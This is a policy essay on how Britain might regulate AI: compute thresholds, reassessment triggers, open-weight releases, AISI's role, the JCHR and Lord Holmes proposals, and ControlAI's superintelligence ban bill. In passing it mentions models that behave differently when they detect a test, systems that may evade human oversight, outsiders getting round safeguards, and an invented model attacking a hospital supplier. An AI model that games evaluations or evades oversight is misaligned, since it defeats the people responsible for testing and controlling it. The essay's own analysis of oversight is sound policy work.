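A frontier bill has to identify a small number of models without naming products that will be out of date within a year. The committee refers to "designated" high-risk systems, which leaves open how to choose them. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers which measures of a model's performance or computing power would lead them to legislate, Tech Monitor reported. The consultation that ministers later promised was meant to cover this.

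Computing power is the easiest test to apply. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations needed to train a language model as

6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. If Fernhill's model has 300 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, its training takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's main frontier AI law. A developer can work this out before training starts, so it knows early whether the rules will apply.

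The computing power used to train a model does not measure how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. A small model can learn from a large one's answers, and a trained model can become more capable if it has longer to work on each problem. A fixed computing threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models while still covering some harmless ones.

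Testing what a model can do addresses people's worries more directly. But a developer can get results only after building much of the model, and those results depend on how hard the testers try. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. The developer would have some reason not to test too carefully, since finding a dangerous ability would bring it more regulation.

The regulator could instead designate particular models or companies, using several kinds of evidence. That would be more flexible and harder to avoid. But companies could lobby over designations and challenge them in court, and a developer might not know whether the law applied to it until the regulator decided.

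These methods work better together. A computing threshold could determine who has to notify the regulator, tests could determine who faces the stricter duties, and designation could cover a dangerous model below the threshold. Ministers could update the threshold through regulations, with a vote in Parliament, without needing a new Act each time.

OpenAI prefers rules that concentrate on the biggest companies, while TechRadar supports the principle that rules should follow a model's capability. The two approaches would treat some small companies differently, because a start-up with 20 staff can adapt a powerful model that someone else has published. Exempting the start-up because it is small would leave a gap in the law, but charging it the full cost of testing might put it out of business. The state could use a levy on the largest developers to pay for tests on small developers' models.

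### When should a developer have to test again?

AI companies change their products constantly, so a safety assessment only describes a model as it was when assessed. The committee wants any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment. Including use seems right. According to Rough, some researchers think safety depends on where and how people use a model as well as on what it can do. The same model carries more risk if it can run commands on a power company's network than if it only drafts letters.

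Lawyers would argue about which changes to a model count as "material". If the term covered every update, developers might delay security fixes while waiting for approval. But if it covered only completely new models, a company could release a cautious version, pass the assessment, and add internet access a week later. The bill could list changes that always count, such as a large amount of extra training, a new ability to act without supervision, or the removal of a safeguard. It could also let developers make urgent repairs at once and report them afterwards.

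Sometimes the risk rises even though the developer has changed nothing, because an outsider discovers a new way to get round the safeguards. The law would therefore also need to let new evidence trigger a reassessment, perhaps by allowing the regulator or AISI to ask for one.

### What about models that nobody can recall?

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and they are most of what someone needs to run it. Once a developer publishes them, as some do, anyone with suitable computers can copy the model, change it and remove its safety filters, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A power to suspend a service would achieve very little once thousands of people had the model themselves.

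The committee therefore wants stronger safeguards for this kind of release. A sensible rule would require open-weight models to be assessed with their filters removed, because some users will remove them. A developer could also offer the model through its own website for a few months first, while the model can still be withdrawn, and then publish the weights if no serious problem appears.

Supporters of open models argue the opposite, that openness makes models safer. Moez Draief told peers that it lets many people examine a model, test it in different settings and provide fixes, according to UK Parliament. He thought that relying on a few engineers to define safety would leave problems undiscovered. He had a good point about most models, and openness also helps researchers who could never get access to a closed one. But a fix only works on copies where it is installed, and a criminal who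 has the old version has no reason to install it.

In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), a peer warned against giving the largest companies the power to "throttle" disruptive innovators. Restricting open models would probably help those companies, since start-ups would have to rent models from them. That is a reason to apply the rules only to the few models whose misuse could cause very serious harm.

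The Chinese open-weight models that Narayan mentioned to MPs also worry the committee, because they are cheap and easy to get and so could spread widely through the economy. A British regulator could not stop their publication, but it could tell a British bank or hospital not to run a particular model and make cloud companies check the models they host. Those measures would protect important services, but attackers could still get the models.

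### Should the testers also be the enforcers?

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making AISI an independent regulator with the power to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes the same proposal, arguing that AISI already has the technical expertise. Very few people know how to test these models, and most of them could earn far more at an AI company, so Britain might struggle to staff two organisations. A single body could also act faster in an emergency because its inspectors wouldn't have to persuade a separate regulator.

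The BIST Committee prefers two separate bodies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends keeping AISI out of regulation. It proposes that AISI improve the science of testing, promote international standards and support third-party assessments. Besides making companies more willing to cooperate, separating AISI from the regulator could help keep its research impartial. If AISI had approved a model that later caused a disaster, its staff would have an interest in finding that their tests were sound.

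Splitting the work between AISI and a new regulator would work only if the regulator had some technical staff. Without engineers, it would have trouble disagreeing with AISI or the companies. The bill could let the regulator order a test from AISI and set a deadline for the result. It could also require both bodies to publish what happened, so that MPs would not have to ask. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted to know whether any developer had declined to make a change that AISI asked for.

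Private evaluators could also do some of the testing. Random Lengths News reports that California has passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Using private evaluators would bring more people into testing and suit the BIST Committee's hope of exporting British testing services. The usual worry is that an auditor paid by the developer will be reluctant to fail it. The regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

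Some politicians don't want any new regulator. In June 2026, a peer who had served in the last Conservative government told the Lords that existing regulators should apply a set of principles to AI and balance these against their duties to support growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament. The peer also praised AISI. Relying on existing regulators is reasonable for AI used by a bank, which is already regulated, but works less well for the training of frontier models, which no regulator oversees.

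In my invented example, two bodies would probably have taken a few days longer than one. That delay seems acceptable in exchange for honest test results when a developer is planning a release months ahead, but not when its model is attacking a hospital supplier. The regulator should therefore be able to impose a short emergency suspension on its own and ask AISI for evidence before extending it.

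### What the £400 billion does and doesn't show

The committee based its £400 billion figure on an OECD estimate that AI could raise annual growth in UK labour productivity by between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points over the next decade. It applied this range to the current size of the economy. The top of the range gives £38 billion of extra output a year. Compounded over ten years, an extra 1.3% a year makes the economy about 14% larger, which gives the £400 billion. The bottom of the range gives about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

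The headline figure is at the optimistic end of a wide range, and its link to safeguards depends on the committee's argument about trust. That argument may well hold for some firms, but a regulator's power to pause a training run won't persuade an accountant who avoids AI because it gets sums wrong.

As a rough calculation, if a safety law increased the £400 billion gain by 1%, it would be worth £4 billion after ten years. If it delayed adoption everywhere by a year, the economy would be around £40 billion smaller at that point than without the delay. Neither number is a forecast, and a law for a handful of developers seems unlikely to cause such a delay. A serious accident could also delay adoption. The main argument for the safeguards has to be the harm they might prevent.

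### The G20 deadline

The committee gave ministers three months, until 18 February 2027, to publish their objectives for Britain's year leading the G20. It wants them to name their negotiating priorities, the minister responsible for each and the milestones. The subjects should include access to models, safety assessments, incident reporting and high-risk releases. The committee also wants ministers to assess the options for a treaty or convention, on which it has issued its own call for evidence.

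The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK, so publishing in February would leave about nine months for negotiation. That is very little time for a treaty, but countries might be able to agree what an incident report should contain, or to accept each other's safety tests. Downing Street has already named quick incident reporting and independent checks among the aims of the agreement Burnham wants. If ministers publish those objectives without a bill, British negotiators will be asking other countries to accept duties that Britain has not placed on its own developers.

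## Should one law cover every use of AI?

A law for frontier developers would do little for someone whose job application is rejected by ordinary recruitment software. The JCHR and Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, therefore want a comprehensive bill that would cover AI across its uses, including the organisations that deploy it. Their proposals are the two fullest in Britain, but the JCHR wants a powerful new regulator, while Holmes's bill would mainly coordinate the existing ones.

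### What the JCHR wants

The JCHR's September report has 233 paragraphs and makes 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). Ten of the JCHR's twelve members attended the meeting at which the committee agreed the report.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concentrated on the rights to equality, privacy, and an effective remedy, meaning a practical way to put things right after somebody breaches your rights. It heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, scans faces in public without consent, and flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that AI can also identify people from supposedly anonymous data by combining several datasets.

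The JCHR wants duties to increase with risk. Requirements would be light for software used for shopping or planning a party, and much heavier for software that could seriously affect someone's rights. The Act would contain broad principles, with the detail set out in codes of practice.

Some uses would be illegal. Rijo lists subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data such as face scans. These bans would mostly protect privacy and equality, and a public consultation would settle their exact limits. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants to prohibit very powerful AI, including superintelligence, where it risks widespread and very serious harm. This is the most drastic proposal in the report, but the committee left it out of its press release.

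High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Prior approval matters most for discrimination, because people harmed by a biased system often never find out. Everyone in the supply chain would also have to make reasonable checks (due diligence) for dangers to human rights, with stricter duties for those with more control over the system.

The due diligence proposal responds to a weakness in existing law. The Human Rights Act 1998 covers only public authorities, and the Equality Act 2010's rules on services may not apply to a developer that sells only to other businesses. According to Mondaq, developers can also use their contracts to exclude liability, even for harm they caused.

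The right to a remedy depends on people knowing that an organisation used AI. The JCHR would require organisations to disclose their use of AI when it could significantly affect someone, and to give "a full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for. Developers would also have to pass enough information down the supply chain for their customers to do their own checks.

A single independent oversight body would enforce all this. It would test systems, run the approval scheme, block launches, order products off the market, publish binding codes and penalise companies that broke them. It would keep a public record of incidents and be the first place to take a complaint. It could also order a remedy for an individual without an expensive court case.

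Separately, developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which would be given a basis in statute. The JCHR's bill would therefore include much of what the BIST Committee wants for frontier AI. It would need to specify whether AISI or the oversight body would make the final decision on a model that both had tested.

The JCHR wants the bill to give full effect to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international agreement on the subject. Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it, and the committee wants ministers to publish a timetable for ratifying it.

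Not all the committee's witnesses thought the law was failing. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The ICO knows data protection law better than anyone on the committee, but its view covers only one of the three rights and doesn't address the complaint that nobody can stop a discriminatory product before it goes on sale.

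### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is much shorter, with nine clauses. It would require the government to create an AI Authority, which would look for gaps between existing regulators, keep their approaches consistent, check that they take account of AI and review whether older laws still work. Holmes describes the authority in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now* as a "horizontally focused" coordinator of regulators, meaning that it would work across sectors.

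The Authority would have to follow principles such as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a right to challenge decisions. These closely match the five principles that the Conservative government published in its 2023 White Paper and asked regulators to follow voluntarily.

The bill also has specific duties for companies:

- Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would appoint a responsible officer to keep that use safe, ethical and free of unlawful discrimination.
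- It would let auditors accredited by the Authority inspect its systems.
- Anyone training AI would give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and confirm that they had consent.
- Anyone supplying a product that involves AI would label it clearly and let customers give or refuse consent in advance.

Ministers would fill in most of the detail through regulations, which could create offences and fines. The bill would also set up a public engagement programme and sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

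The duty to appoint an AI officer shows how hard it is to write one rule for every user. Britain has about 5.5 million private businesses, so if one in five used AI, the country would need 1.1 million AI officers. Many would be plumbers or hairdressers who use a chatbot to write emails. Ministers could presumably have made the duty much lighter for small firms, but the text left that to them.

Holmes introduced the bill in November 2023. Peers debated it at second reading on 22 March 2024 and passed it in May, but it fell at that summer's general election before MPs could debate it. Holmes reintroduced it, almost unchanged, on 4 March 2025. It appears to have got no further than first reading and lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026.

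By then Holmes had shifted his argument from the bill's contents to the need for a bill of any kind. In February, he wrote in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) that Britain could no longer accept "wait and see". In June, early in the new session, he made his case in a short debate that could not end in a vote.

| | JCHR's proposed AI bill | Holmes's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Recommendations, with no draft clauses | A complete but short text |
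| New body | A regulator with its own enforcement powers | An authority that coordinates existing regulators |
| Banned uses | Yes, with details after consultation | None listed |
| Approval before release | For high-risk systems | No |
| Duties on companies | Due diligence, graded by role and risk | An AI officer, audits, labels and training-data records |
| Help for one person | The regulator can order a remedy | A principle of redress, but no new complaints route |
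| Frontier models | Compulsory submission to AISI | No separate rules |

### One job application

Suppose a 57-year-old woman called Dana applies for an office job at a delivery company. The company receives 2,000 applications and uses software from another firm to score them. The software recommends rejecting 1,800, including Dana's. A manager approves the whole list in three hours, or six seconds per person. Dana gets an email saying that other candidates were stronger. The manager doesn't know that the software marks people down if they left education a long time ago.

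Dana may well have a good claim for age discrimination under the Equality Act, which covers employers. But the email doesn't mention software, so she has little reason to suspect that the company used it. If she does, she can ask the company for the personal data it holds about her, which might include her score. She can also complain to the ICO for free. The ICO can order the company to change its practices, but it cannot award her compensation.

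Dana can also go to an employment tribunal. It charges no fee, but most people would want a lawyer, and she would need some evidence that the software disadvantaged older applicants. The company or its supplier has the figures that could show this. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could support her, but it can take on only a few cases.

Data protection law gives people extra safeguards when a company makes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. They have the right to get information about the decision, give their side, have a person review it and contest the result. The delivery company could say that it made no such decision, because a manager approved the list.

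The JCHR wants to rule out that argument. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the committee's view that a "human in the loop" should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result. A manager who spends six seconds on an application and cannot see how the software scored it would almost certainly fail that test. Ministers could make this change without an AI bill, because the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, already lets them do so through regulations.

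The rest of the JCHR's plan would need a new Act. If the rules treated recruitment as high-risk, which seems likely, the software firm would need approval before selling its product. A tester who submitted the same application with different graduation dates would probably spot the problem within an hour. The company would have to tell Dana that it used AI and explain why. She could then take her complaint to the oversight body, which could order a remedy for her and take the software off the market, so other applicants would benefit too.

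Approval would not catch every problem, because the delivery company might add its own scoring rules after buying an approved product, or train the product on records of its past hires, who were mostly young. The regulator could not approve every employer's settings, so the employer's own due diligence would matter here.

Under Holmes's bill, Dana would see a label before she applied and could refuse consent. But the bill doesn't specify what an employer must offer someone who refuses, so she might lose her chance of the job. An accredited auditor could find the age problem, and the company's AI officer would be responsible for dealing with it. The AI Authority would probably also report that no regulator specialises in recruitment, the kind of gap analysis Narayan could not produce for the JCHR. Dana would still have to rely on the ICO or a tribunal.

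Dana would have more recourse if a bank had refused her a loan. She could complain to the bank and then, for free, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. Its decision binds the bank if she accepts it. Job applicants have nothing similar, and giving them an ombudsman might help Dana more than some parts of either proposal. It would also help applicants whom a human manager rejects unfairly.

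### The dispute over a single regulator

The June debate was Holmes's best chance of the session to get an answer from the government (full text in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Seventeen members spoke before the minister, most for about two minutes, and they disagreed most sharply over who should regulate AI.

Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, argued against a single AI regulator. He wanted a fairly short Act requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles. He said Parliament had to move quickly and avoid another Online Safety Act, with people "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time".

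Lord Markham, another Conservative, thought one body could not regulate AI across business, health, education, defence and the media. The lawyers Ludlam and colleagues similarly worry that the central body in the JCHR's plan could lack specialist knowledge and impose the same approach on hospitals and law firms. Lord Young of Acton feared that more red tape would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments.

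Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, disagreed, using his own profession as an example. He listed the problems AI causes for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and automated decisions, and said exactly the same problems arise elsewhere. He wanted one set of principles with adjustments for each sector, and preferably one regulator.

Both sides have a point, because some of the problems AI raises are common to every sector and others are not. A test for age bias in hiring software would look much the same at a bank and a supermarket, but judging whether an AI model reads chest X-rays well enough requires doctors. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, said defence needs its own approach. She described an American targeting system that made 1,000 decisions an hour, too quickly for anyone to check whether each target was legitimate.

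A single body can regulate across many sectors. The ICO already covers hospitals, banks, schools and shops, and the equality commission has a similarly wide remit. But each enforces a fairly well-defined body of law. The JCHR's proposed regulator would have to approve products, investigate incidents, write codes and settle individual complaints, which is a much larger job and would take years to staff.

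Harper's and Holmes's positions are closer than they sound, because both want Parliament to put principles into law and leave most enforcement to existing regulators. Holmes would also create an AI Authority to check that the regulators are doing this. Harper's objection to a single regulator applies much more strongly to the JCHR's plan than to Holmes's bill, although the AI Authority would still cost money and ask regulators for information.

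Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said that regulators understand their own sectors and that ministers had written to 19 of them in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Holmes asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator, and how people can expect consistent treatment. Lloyd replied that consistency is not always the most important principle. That reasonably answers his second question, but she didn't answer the first, which matters more to someone like Dana.

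A coordinating body seems the better first step for most everyday uses, provided it can do more than write reports. It could have the power to name a lead regulator when several are involved, and to act itself when there is none. This would keep doctors in charge of medical AI and give job applicants somewhere to take complaints. It would also cost far less than the JCHR's regulator, though it would work badly if existing regulators stayed as short of money as some say they are.

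The public seems to want tougher regulation of AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told peers that the Ada Lovelace Institute had found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But the figure doesn't show whether people would prefer a single new regulator to stronger powers for existing regulators.

### One bill or two?

Covering frontier models and everyday uses in one bill could unite people who would not otherwise campaign for the same law. Anti-discrimination groups, musicians worried about copyright and scientists worried about losing control of AI would all have a reason to support it. The JCHR included members of both Houses and several parties when it agreed its report, which suggests that the combination can work politically.

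Another danger is that a narrow bill would be the only one. According to UK Parliament's transcript, one witness told the JCHR that ministers had described their planned law as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. Governments have limited time for legislation, and ministers who had already passed one AI Act might feel little pressure to bring another.

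However, the June debate suggests that supporters of "an AI bill" do not all want the same bill. Lord Watson of Invergowrie wanted binding rules for the most powerful models. Lord Black of Brentwood wanted ministers to enforce existing copyright and competition law first. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make AISI an independent statutory body, and had drafted a private member's bill to do so, but it was not selected in the ballot. Baroness Harding of Winscombe thought the moral questions needed a commission like the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology in the 1980s.

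Harding's example also shows how long a careful approach can take. The government set up the Warnock committee in 1982, and Parliament passed the resulting Act in 1990. That law has lasted well, but AI can change a great deal in eight years.

In the 2024 King's Speech, the government promised a frontier bill, with requirements for those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Peers accused ministers of breaking that promise, and Harper asked why the government had dropped its commitment to "a cross-sector approach". But the government could keep its promise in full by regulating only frontier developers, which would give Holmes almost nothing he asked for.

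Recent British laws offer some evidence that wide bills are slow. Ministers published a Green Paper on internet safety in October 2017, and the Online Safety Act's first main duties took effect in March 2025, so Harper's seven years is about right. Part of the delay came from a dispute over rules on legal but harmful material for adults, which ministers eventually removed from the bill. The dispute also held up child protection measures that had much wider support.

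The Data (Use and Access) Bill had a similar problem in 2025. It covered subjects from digital identity to records of underground pipes, but peers repeatedly added amendments to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used. The two Houses sent the bill back and forth for weeks before the Lords gave way. Amendments have to fall within a bill's scope, so a bill about every use of AI would attract the copyright dispute again, and probably many others. A bill about testing frontier models would be easier to keep to its subject.

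The two subjects also differ in urgency. A power to pause frontier models needs a new Act, and little could replace it in the meantime. Ministers could help people like Dana without a new Act, for example by tightening the rules on automated decisions through regulations and giving the equality commission more money in the next Budget. Neither step would require MPs to agree on a definition of AI.

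Two bills therefore seem better than one, with the frontier bill first. After so many missed dates, campaigners have good reason to worry that the second would never arrive. Ministers could reduce that risk by publishing the wider bill in draft at the same time, so that a joint committee could start taking evidence on it while MPs debated the frontier bill.

They would also need to plan the institutions together. The JCHR and the BIST Committee each want a new regulator, and a government that accepted both reports as written could end up with two, plus AISI and the existing regulators. One new body could instead start with frontier models, which no regulator currently oversees, and take on the coordinating role once Parliament had passed the second Act.

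## Could a law ban superintelligent AI?

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the JCHR, wants Parliament to make it a crime to build superintelligent AI in Britain. On 8 September 2026 he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the ten-minute rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and published it the day before, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

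The Artificial Superintelligence Bill is Sobel's own. The report of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel presented six days after the bill, did not adopt it. The report does recommend banning some very powerful AI, but only as one part of a comprehensive bill. The committee had heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wrote a book on superintelligence.

MPs were due to debate the bill at second reading on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills. The Commons sits for only about five hours on a Friday, and there appears to be no record of a debate. The bill was not among the 28 that UK Parliament listed for 4 December. Sobel can name another Friday while the session lasts, but bills from the ballot have priority.

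### The campaign behind the bill

ControlAI has spent at least two years recruiting parliamentarians. By December 2025, more than 100 lawmakers had backed its campaign, including members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to California Insider, the supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. The total had passed 125 by the time Sobel argued for his bill in a PoliticsHome article.

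The group also helps individual members. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked it for its support when he opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Peers raised superintelligence on at least four days in under four weeks that winter. On one of those days, Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

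Sobel had worked with the group before. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes their proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it.

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists among the signatories 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

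The September letter is a better measure of support for a ban than ControlAI's larger totals. The first 100 lawmakers supported a statement, quoted by Sobel in LabourList, calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Someone who wanted only compulsory testing could have signed that. The letter's signatories make up roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, a respectable number for such a drastic proposal but far too few to pass it.

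The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In January 2026 it had told peers that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether it was achievable, Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. A week later Lord Leong said that ministers would legislate where necessary, but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation or harming the country's competitiveness (Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). Ministers did acknowledge the danger, with Narayan writing in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

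### What the draft would make illegal

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses. An MP can introduce a ten-minute rule bill without publishing its full text, so any version that MPs eventually debate could differ from this draft.

Most definitions of superintelligence compare AI with human intelligence. One peer told the Lords in January that superintelligence meant AI that surpasses people "across all domains" (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American bill to ban superintelligence (the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). The bill covers AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

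ControlAI defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police).

This definition avoids arguments about whether a machine that writes brilliant physics papers but cannot plan a holiday is cleverer than a person. It also focuses on loss of control, which is why people are worried. But it could have odd results, such as covering a fairly stupid program that was extremely good at disabling police computers while excluding a brilliant scientific model that could not act outside a laboratory. The draft also leaves it unclear whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one.

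Anyone who intentionally developed, deployed or operated such a system would commit an offence, as would anyone who recklessly risked developing one. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus a daily fine if it carried on. For a company with a turnover of £30 billion, that means up to £3 billion and then about £4 million a day. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, except for anything investigators needed as evidence.

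### Which precursors could a regulator measure?

A ban on finished superintelligence would be almost impossible to enforce, because by definition the system could defeat the people enforcing the ban. The draft therefore also covers "precursors", meaning the resources, abilities and research that could lead to superintelligence.

| Precursor | What the draft would do | How easily someone could measure it |
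|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what | Fairly easily, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide |
| Breaking into computer systems | Require precautions against improving this ability | Fairly easily, since AISI already tests it |
| Manipulating people into serious harm | Require precautions | With difficulty, because testers cannot ethically try it on volunteers |
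| Obtaining money and other resources | Require precautions | Partly, in simulated markets and businesses |
| Developing weapons and other dangerous technology | Require precautions | Partly, though knowledge is easier to test than practical work |
| AI research without human approval | Ban it | With difficulty from outside, but company records would help |

The four abilities in the middle of the table count only if the AI can exercise them with little or no meaningful human direction.

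Computing power is the most promising of these for a regulator. The draft would not limit how much a developer could use, but the American bill would pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 3,000 of them would take a little over three months to reach 10²⁵. A cloud company would notice a customer that size, even if it couldn't tell what the customer was training.

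The rules on abilities would be much harder to apply because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. A model that gets better at writing software will usually also get better at finding flaws in it. The draft would therefore require developers to manage abilities that could transfer to hacking. But AI companies make a lot of their money from coding tools, so this provision could affect some of their most valuable products.

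An improvement would be "material" if an expert considered it a meaningful increase. Nearly every frontier model of recent years would probably count as a material improvement by that standard, given how quickly results on AISI's cyber tests have improved. Sobel wrote in LabourList that a law aimed at the most powerful systems could let specialised, tool-like AI thrive. It might, but it would restrict general-purpose models much more.

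The ban on automated AI research is more precise, and it addresses AISI's warning to the prime minister about AI that improves itself. A company would break the law if it let AI substantially shape the aims or methods of AI research without a person approving them before each important stage. The penalties would be the same as for building superintelligence.

ControlAI's draft would not require the person approving research to understand it. An engineer who approved 200 experiments in ten minutes might satisfy its approval requirement. Elsewhere, the draft deals with this problem by counting an AI's hacking as independent even if a person had "nominal or perfunctory" involvement. The same wording would improve the research clause.

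### Would a developer know that it was breaking the law?

People need to be able to foresee whether their conduct is a crime, particularly when the maximum sentence is life, and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires this. ControlAI's definition of superintelligence gives developers very little warning, because nobody can measure how close a model is to outmanoeuvring the army. Developers would have to rely on the rules on precursors for that warning.

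Fernhill AI, the invented company whose half-trained model proved unexpectedly good at hacking, did not intend that result, so the offence of intentional development probably would not apply. But the draft presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence once a developer's work has materially improved a precursor ability. A court could find Fernhill reckless if it kept training without taking the result seriously and a reasonable developer would have stopped. The company's failure to act on its own test would count against it.

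The home secretary would run this system and could order Fernhill to stop for up to six months, even if it had complied with every rule. Fernhill would have some reason to report accidents honestly, because the draft promises a scheme to reduce the fear of prosecution for companies that do so and had taken the right precautions.

So the bill would give Fernhill notice well before any disaster, provided ministers wrote good regulations. Ministers would have to publish their reasons for the precautions and review them at least every six months. But most regulations under the bill would take effect without a vote unless MPs or peers objected. Parliament would create a crime that carries a life sentence and leave ministers to decide much of what it covered.

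Fernhill's position would be far worse if it had deliberately trained its model to find security flaws. The draft treats work designed to improve a precursor ability as helping to develop superintelligence, and it doesn't accept good intentions as a defence. A firm building an autonomous tool to test hospitals' security could therefore be in breach, because the same ability would work against a hospital that hadn't given permission.

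The draft might also make some of AISI's work illegal. Safety researchers sometimes train a model further to find out how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands. The draft applies to government bodies and has no exemption for this work, so AISI's scientists could commit an offence while checking whether others had broken the law. ControlAI surely didn't intend that, and it would be easy to fix. The draft also contains smaller mistakes, such as a reference to the wrong subsection in the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions. A select committee examining a draft bill could find such problems before they did any harm.

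### Can Parliament ban something that nobody has built?

In 2001 Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, in order to prevent human cloning. Nobody was known to have cloned a person, and MPs did not need to know whether it was possible before banning it. The government's point that experts disagree about whether superintelligence is achievable is therefore a weak objection to a ban.

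Peers discussing a moratorium in January used a related example, the 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in a laboratory (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The Warnock committee recommended the limit in 1984, long before anyone could keep embryos alive for that long. It became law and influenced rules in other countries.

Both precedents support legislating early, but their limits are easier to apply than ControlAI's definition. A doctor knows how an embryo was created, and a scientist can tell when one reaches the 14-day limit, whereas applying ControlAI's definition requires predicting whether an AI system could overthrow the state.

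The cloning law also shows how definitions can fail. Parliament passed it within weeks of a High Court ruling that cloned embryos fell outside an earlier Act, because that Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. Higher courts later disagreed with the ruling. ControlAI's broad wording makes it less likely that a new technique will escape the law, but it also makes it hard for developers to know whether the law applies to them.

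A ban on superintelligence alone would do little harm if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, as supporters could point out. But the precursor rules would restrict work that companies are doing now, whether or not anyone could ever build superintelligence. Whether those restrictions are justified depends on how likely and how near superintelligence is. Lord Leong told peers in February that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament (2026)). If there is even a modest chance that they are right, waiting for experts to agree would be a serious risk.

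### What would a ban in one country achieve?

A ban would stop very little at first because, as Narayan told MPs, the main developers train their models outside the UK. The draft would cover a project if a substantial part of its technical or organisational work happened in the UK, so it might apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London even if the computers were in the United States. But the company could move those staff. Work done wholly abroad would not be an offence, even if the resulting system threatened Britain.

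Critics also argue that a country that stops development will give its rivals an advantage. Mondaq notes that AI companies' chief executives now say development should slow down but still fear losing an arms race. Britain could also lose researchers and some of its already limited influence over American companies. Anthropic, for example, decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, according to Mondaq.

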